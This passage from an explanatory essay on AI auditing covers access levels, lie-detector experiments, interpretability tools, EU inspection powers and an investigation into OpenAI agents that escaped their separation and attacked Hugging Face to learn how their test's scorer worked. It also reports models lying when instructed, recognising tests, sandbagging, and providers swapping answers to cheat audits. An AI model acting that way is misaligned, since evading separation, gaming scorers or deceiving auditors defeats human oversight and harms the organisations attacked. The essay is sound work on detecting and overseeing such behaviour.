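In the first task, the detector estimated the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, including the person's group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps in approval rates. The detector used 4 to 100 queries to a classifier, half from each group.

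Enlarging the detector reduced its average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For detectors with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

Access beyond the model's outputs matters little here because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs. An auditor can send 100 applications, half from each group, and subtract one approval rate from the other. If both rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, and sending more applications reduces it.

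That subtraction takes almost no computing power, so it is surprising that larger detectors did so much better. The detectors' design probably explains part of this. With 100 queries, the main version received 5,450 numbers describing the queries and the distances between them, and the smallest detectors had only one neuron per layer to process them. An auditor who only counted approvals would not have this problem.

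### Detecting swapped answers

A provider could cheat on a fairness audit by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if an auditor submitted an applicant from a penalised postcode, the provider could return the answer for a similar applicant whom the model approves. In the second task, the detector received one query and one response, and had to determine whether the model had given that response to that query. The models were another 1,500 small classifiers, and the detector was tested on ones it had not seen in training.

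With only the yes-or-no prediction, the detector scored an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it was trained on. On average, the logit added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

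How much the logit helped detect cheating depended on how carefully the provider chose the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues normally chose one whose logit was about as far from zero as the original's, but in a variation they used the most similar input with the opposite answer. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with logits near zero, and a detector given the logit identified them almost perfectly.

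The score of 0.50 comes from a detector that classified each response separately and had no other information about the model that was supposed to have produced it. Swapped answers may still be detectable through an API. An auditor could submit the same application again through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, which the experiment didn't test. An auditor with the weights of the first layer could calculate what its activations should be for the submitted input, and a swap would be obvious.

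### Detecting lies told on instruction

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Goyal and colleagues took conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt hidden from the user told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one example, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish, not a city. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

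The detector received the question and the reply, then eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities, and then activations from six depths in the network. It never received the system prompt. The table shows the largest detector's average AUROC across the four models.

| What the detector saw | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
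| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A detector trained on 100 replies with activations from one hidden layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 replies without any hidden-layer activations. The first hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit of access to activations. Once the detector had plenty of data, the other five layers together added about 0.01.

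These averages conceal large differences between the models. The next table shows how many replies with log-probabilities a detector needed to match 100 replies with one hidden layer.

| Model | AUROC with 100 replies and one hidden layer | Replies needed without hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | About 1,000 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | About 3,000 |
| Llama | 0.936 | More than 3,000 (which gave 0.915) |
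| Qwen | 0.983 | More than 3,000 (which gave 0.884) |

The exchange rate was about 10 to 1 for Mistral and 30 to 1 for Gemma, and the experiment found none for Llama or Qwen. An auditor who applied Mistral's rate to Qwen would make far too few queries. The experiment also can't show what 30,000 replies would achieve, because there were fewer than 350 training statements for each model. The detectors had trained on all of them by 3,000 replies, and extra replies only repeated the same facts.

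A detector 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher with 3,000 replies. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best detectors. Collecting the activations took only 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end chips. But detector size is a narrow measure of computing power. An auditor with a large budget would probably use it to run another language model that plans queries and checks replies.

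Such an auditor would also make much better use of the text. Goyal and colleagues reduced each reply to a compressed list of token frequencies, which discarded the word order. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city can see that Llama's reply is false, but this detector could not check replies against facts. The results are therefore a lower bound on what an auditor could do with each set of resources, as the researchers acknowledge. For text, the bound is probably much too low. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Parrack and colleagues, in which detectors that read activations were only slightly better than black-box ones.

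### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Auditors most need a lie detector when they can't check the facts, for instance when a model describes its own knowledge or intentions. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same detectors, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model changed its usual answer to a multiple-choice question about weapons when the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, the user asked only whether the model knew the answer, and the model falsely said it didn't. In the third, the model described its character as the opposite of what it normally claimed.

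In the study, the average AUROC with 3,000 replies and full access to the activations fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Each cell below gives the score with text alone, then the score with full access. A dash means the collection had no suitable replies from that model.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.74 | – |
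| False denial of knowledge | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.63, 0.87 | – |
| False self-description | 0.73, 0.81 | – | – | 0.65, 0.79 |

Even the best of these scores, Qwen's 0.87, is doubtful. In that test, all the lies were denials, while many of the honest replies were not, so a detector could score well by recognising denials. When the researchers compared false denials only with honest ones, Qwen's score dropped to 0.62, although they had just 47 honest denials. The scores for Llama and Mistral didn't drop.

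More access or data sometimes made the detectors worse. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, going from log-probabilities to full access lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 for Mistral. With full access, the average score on unfamiliar lies was about 0.70 for detectors trained on 100 to 300 replies and 0.67 for those trained on 3,000, though more data helped in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and test. Without hidden layers, more data improved the average slightly.

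Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned details specific to the lies in their training. Those lies all followed an instruction to deceive. The detector had no access to the instruction, but the model had processed it before replying, so the activations could contain traces of it. A detector could then score almost perfectly by detecting the instruction, but this would not help it catch lies the model told without one. More activations and more examples would make it better at detecting the instruction. A detector given only eight numbers about log-probabilities has less opportunity to learn this shortcut. The explanation also fits the results for Llama, whose detectors did best on false self-descriptions, where the system prompt could again contain an instruction to lie.

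*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested detectors on two Llama models and found overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. These scores came almost entirely from instructed deception, because only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous. The detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception.

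Detectors can learn other shortcuts too. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier research in which linear detectors, which take one weighted sum of the activations, confused lying with negation. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one well-known detector trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on ordinary chat.

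Detectors can transfer well, however. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained detectors on one kind of falsehood and found that they worked well on others. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four types of detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. They also recognised most models with a planted hidden goal, but scored only 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. An auditor could easily have validated these detectors on the other models and then trusted them on that one. Auditors should therefore give little weight to a detector's score on the kinds of lie it was trained on until someone has tested it on several others.

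### From a high score to a usable alarm

A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little use to an auditor, who has to choose one alarm threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested detectors on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its falsification detector had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns triggered an alarm, the detector caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

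Even at the 2% setting, an honest agent that takes 50 turns to finish a task would cause one false alarm on average. If falsification is rare, most of the alarms an auditor investigates will be false.

The experiment also shows how an auditor with only an API can make some use of activations. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, whose weights are not public, so the researchers fed records of what the agents did into an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. This works only if the records contain signs of deception that are detectable in the second model's activations, and it reveals nothing about what happened inside Gemini.

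### White-box tools in late 2026

A lie detector needs labelled examples, but some newer tools let an auditor explore a model without knowing what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

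A description may not be true in every detail, because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model never mentioned this in its text. An auditor who saw only the text would have had no reason to suspect that the model might behave differently in real use.

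In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use their Jacobian lens to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, even if it never does. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. Each Jacobian is a table of how much each later value would change if an earlier one changed slightly. Some positions give very noisy results that corrupt the average. In work they describe as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) group similar activations, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor results.

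*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected individual neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also tested methods of "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Scores on ordinary test questions would fall whether the knowledge was removed or hidden, so internal access has a clear advantage in telling the two apart.

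None of these tools gives a complete account of a model's mechanism, and two leading teams have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning towards more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors on Anthropic's deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

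Reading what a model writes, the alternative to reading its activations, may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This strengthens the case for giving auditors access to activations, but it doesn't make the tools that read them more accurate.

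For now, an auditor can treat a result from a white-box tool as a lead and check it in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude with other interpretability tools and by changing the prompt. For example, if a description of the activations suggests that a model has recognised a test, the auditor can remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

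## What access do outside evaluators get, and what should they get?

Few outside evaluators can use white-box tools on a leading commercial model. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. A few had more, but the developer decided who got it, how much and for how long. Contracts were usually confidential, and developers' reports didn't always name the evaluators.

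Even the most extensive access was limited. The US and UK government institutes and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, obtained some chains of thought, a few internal documents, one staff interview and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety training. Otherwise they relied on an API and on what the company told them. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often only days, and they almost never saw activations or training data. Companies often refused to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the questions useless for testing the next model.

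Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; an API to several versions of the model, with logits, chains of thought and the option to turn filters off | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
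| 2 | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | The company followed its own release procedure for this model | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; white-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
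| 4 | Continuous; all of the above, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to an agreement, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 would already give evaluators more access than customers get, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't return logits or raw chains of thought for their most capable models.

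The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the overall risk. A developer may give the audited model new tools a week after the audit, or run a more dangerous model internally that queries to the public API can't reveal.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest rights of access described here. The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model when the provider's documents and answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.

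The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried. When it chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

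These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office began with written questions, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and its questions covered external evaluation among other subjects. Legal experts disagree about whether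 the Act applies to these incidents.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives rights only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. Other evaluators depend on the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers who sign the Code agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts a developer if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

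The Code also says what evaluators should get, including activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse inputs and outputs from the evaluations without the evaluators' permission. These terms would solve several of the problems Brundage and colleagues describe. But the Code requires each kind of access only "as appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge what is appropriate.

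US law does less for evaluators. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't give evaluators a right of access. Brundage and colleagues report that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while the EU Code covers the first three fully and the last in part. Goyal and colleagues report that some bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies.

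### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so no customer could have tested it through the public API.

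Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits to investigate the agents. They addressed seven agreed questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

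The investigators saw material that outside evaluators almost never get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Despite this extensive outside-the-box access, they had less than black-box access to the main model because they couldn't query it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

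Logs record what the agents did, but not what they would have done in other circumstances. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something more harmful. Wijk and colleagues believe that many agents looked for ways to cheat because the test had given them impossible tasks. An auditor with query access could have tested this by giving the model similar tasks that were possible.

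The investigators also depended on OpenAI to choose the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple text search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Both return visits led them to revise their report significantly, so the two-day investigation originally planned would have produced a less reliable account.

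There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues disclose this and state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

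Goyal and colleagues cite these terms as evidence that auditors still lack authority. The criticism is fair, because the company under investigation set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. They also call this the only external investigation, although OpenAI says it engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

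### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some people propose embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, where they would work alongside the staff and see much of what the staff see. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many independent auditors with limited access. The third assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues resembles embedding. Its lead auditor stays for several years, reviews major training runs and releases as they happen, and can examine any system or decision.

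The Hugging Face case shows the appeal of embedding evaluators. An embedded evaluator might have known about the internal prototype before the incident and could have asked for data without negotiating a new agreement each time. But access alone doesn't ensure that anyone notices a problem, since OpenAI had every log and still missed the attack for a week.

Embedded evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company that provides their access, their colleagues and perhaps their income. Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. Before the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues say the consulting meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

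They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that auditors wait before moving to or from the company, and that at the third level someone other than the company pays. Waiting periods are hard to apply when so few people have the necessary skills. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

A company can allow both internal access and ordinary public access. Embedded evaluators can examine internal models and records, while outsiders with ordinary accounts check whether the public product behaves as the embedded evaluators report. Ordinary accounts are useful because a company could give known auditors a safer model than its customers get. Tests of whether both groups get the same model could reveal such a switch. Some defences, such as monitoring for users who split a harmful project across several accounts, are also hard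 to test from an account with special privileges.

### How well has the case against black-box audits held up?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Later experiments support some of their points much better than others.

Their most general point is that a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it from queries. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can miss backdoors and other unusual failures. Srivastava's results on rare triggers confirm this for language models. But the point depends on the number of inputs. Queries were enough to find nearly all the planted flaws in the stroke models, which had only 25 inputs.

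An auditor with only an API also can't separate the model from the filters and other software around it. This problem has become worse since 2024, because some providers now return only summaries of the model's reasoning. More queries won't solve it, but a version of the API with the filters off and the raw reasoning visible would be enough for many purposes, so the auditor may not need white-box access.

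Casper and colleagues warned that black-box results can mislead because they depend on how the auditor words the questions. The questionnaire experiment by Schwager and colleagues supports this, and better sampling can reduce the problem. Casper and colleagues also warned that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it, which Goyal and colleagues' swapped-answer experiment supports. To address this, auditors need some independent way to check that the answers are genuine.

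The evidence on explanations is more mixed. Casper and colleagues considered black-box explanations of a model's decisions unreliable, and the hint tests support this for explanations the model writes itself. But auditors can use queries alone to show that a factor affects decisions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. They need white-box access only to learn how the factor affects decisions, and even then several explanations may fit.

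White-box access makes some searches much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know how each possible one-character change to a 20-character employer's name affects the chance of a loan. With 36 letters and digits to choose from, there are 700 such changes, and an auditor with only an API has to try them all. An auditor with the weights can compute a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each of the numbers that represent the name. One computation gives a rough estimate for all 700 changes. But if a backdoor has no effect until the whole name is correct, the gradient gives little or no hint of it either.

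The case for interpretability tools is weaker, because they gave mixed results in both AuditBench and Zhong and Muhamed's test. These results come from particular auditors using particular tools, and better tools could produce different results.

Casper and colleagues also valued fine-tuning, because further training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Shone and Dunlap's results on "unlearning" suggest that they were right. But the auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game did poorly even when they could train the models.

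The evidence for outside-the-box access is stronger than the attention it gets in the debate suggests. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, clean models for comparison helped far more than activations did. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the auditing game Marks and colleagues ran, a team with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team with only an API didn't. We can't tell from that game how much the weights helped and how much the data did. But a developer that refuses to share weights could still share training data, earlier versions of the model or records of known problems.

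Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get deeper access when people want more scrutiny, and that conclusion has held up well. The claim in their paper's title, that black-box access is insufficient, is broader. It is too strong if it covers every audit, since black-box access is enough to compare approval rates for two groups.

### Objections to deeper access

According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This is reasonable for average performance, which an auditor can measure directly, but it doesn't hold for claims about how a system works internally or whether a company followed its own safety procedures.

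Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a model's design, training data and internal tools are valuable and an auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" may study confidential documents in an isolated room or computer system, and its members stay out of business decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could use similar rules, lend auditors monitored computers, and give each team only part of the information. These measures work best when only a few people need access, so they suit embedded evaluators better than a large community of researchers.

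Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any safeguards. To prevent theft, Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors de facto white-box access through an interface that lets them read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model without copying its weights.

The interface would need limits, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix. An auditor who sees the list before and after that step for 4,096 independent inputs can solve for the entire matrix, apart from rounding errors. The company could restrict how many activations leave its computers, or let auditors upload a detector and return only its scores. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested got nearly all the benefit of activations from a single hidden layer, so limited access could still be very useful.

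Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to pass. Secure hardware may be able to protect both the model and the tests. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used encrypted areas of computer chips to keep both confidential, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until this works at full scale, protecting the tests will sometimes make the model less secure. A company that turns off its logs to hide an auditor's tests, for example, also loses a way to detect theft. The EU's rules allow the Commission to turn off logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

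Privacy matters most for training data and for records of customers' conversations. An auditor may need the conversation records to learn how customers typically use a model, and privacy law restricts who can see some of them. Companies could remove personal details, or have staff run the auditor's program on the records and return only totals. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in the Hugging Face investigation, which is a reason to check such summaries against a random sample of the originals, under strict supervision.

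Deeper audits cost more, although access to a model's internals isn't always the expensive part. The API credits for the Hugging Face investigation would have cost about as much as an entire level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs, but also expect auditors to need more computing power as models become more dangerous. Spending on an audit should match the stakes, so a chatbot that recommends films doesn't need a years-long audit by a whole team.

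A company that won't share internals can sometimes offer auditors more queries instead, but the number needed to make up for the missing access varies so much between tasks and models that neither side should assume a figure without testing it.

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This would discourage companies from refusing. Some refusals are legitimate, so an independent body would have to settle disputes.

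### The least access that could support each claim

The table applies these findings to the five kinds of claim that auditors make. The access listed under "Least access" could be enough to justify the claim under the good conditions described in the last column.

| Claim | Least access | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaved on the inputs tried | Black-box | A record of the inputs, outputs, dates, settings and model version |
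| A functional description, for a short list of known inputs | Black-box | Enough queries to cover the range, and a test on new inputs |
| A functional description, for free text | Black-box, but only for average behaviour on a stated kind of prompt | A sample that resembles real use, which usually requires the developer's or customer's records |
| A structural fact: which model the API serves | Black-box | A trustworthy copy or official API for comparison |
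| A structural fact: the model's width | Grey-box (log-probabilities) | Knowledge of the general design, and a reason to believe that the provider hasn't disguised the width |
| The mechanism | White-box | Experiments that change the activations, and agreement on how much detail the explanation should include |
| The absence of a hidden behaviour | Black-box if the auditor can try every input; otherwise no kind of access is currently enough | For a weaker claim, a search method with a known success rate on similar models |

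Documents from the developer can sometimes replace technical tests. For example, the developer could tell the auditor the model's width. The auditor would then be relying on the developer's honesty, and the audit report should say so.

The last row doesn't make searching for hidden behaviours pointless. Suppose an auditor initially puts the chance that a model has one at 10%. The search method finds 60% of such behaviours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy models. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

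(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

With a method that finds 95% of them, it would fall to about 0.6%. Deeper access is worth having if it raises the detection rate enough, and experiments with planted flaws can measure the increase. But the detection rate in an experiment applies to a real audit only if the planted behaviours resemble the real ones and the auditors have similar prior knowledge.

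### What an audit report should disclose

People use "grey-box" to mean different things, so a report should list what the auditor could see and change. It should name the model version and state whether filters were on, whether the reasoning was raw or summarised, and whether the auditor used a special account. It should also list what the auditor requested and didn't get. In the Hugging Face investigation, the most important unmet request was to query the main model.

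Auditors should report how many queries they made, how they chose them, how many were independent, how often they repeated each one, and who or what judged the replies. If they searched adaptively, they should describe where they searched and not present the result as a failure rate.

Prior knowledge can make an audit much easier, but it is easy to leave out of the audit report because it doesn't look like a form of access. The report should include what the auditor knew at the start and who supplied that information. It should also give the method's detection and false-alarm rates on models with known contents, if anyone has measured them.

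Readers also need to know who paid, who chose the questions, and whether the company could delay, edit or redact the report. Brundage and colleagues add that every conclusion should come with the conditions that would make it invalid, such as a new model version or a change to the filters. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for standard "audit cards" that would record details including the type of access.

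For the imaginary loan model, a bad report might say that "a grey-box audit found evidence of postcode bias". A better one would say that the auditor:

- sent 500 pairs of applications between 2 and 6 November 2026, through an ordinary customer account, to a named version of the model;
- drew the applications at random from 12,000 that the lender supplied, and changed only the postcode;
- chose the postcodes after reading a complaint from a rejected applicant;
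- found different decisions in 40 pairs, 36 of which went against the postcode in the complaint;
- saw no log-probabilities, activations or training data, and so can't say why the postcode matters;
- received a fixed fee from the lender, which checked the report for factual errors but couldn't change its conclusions.
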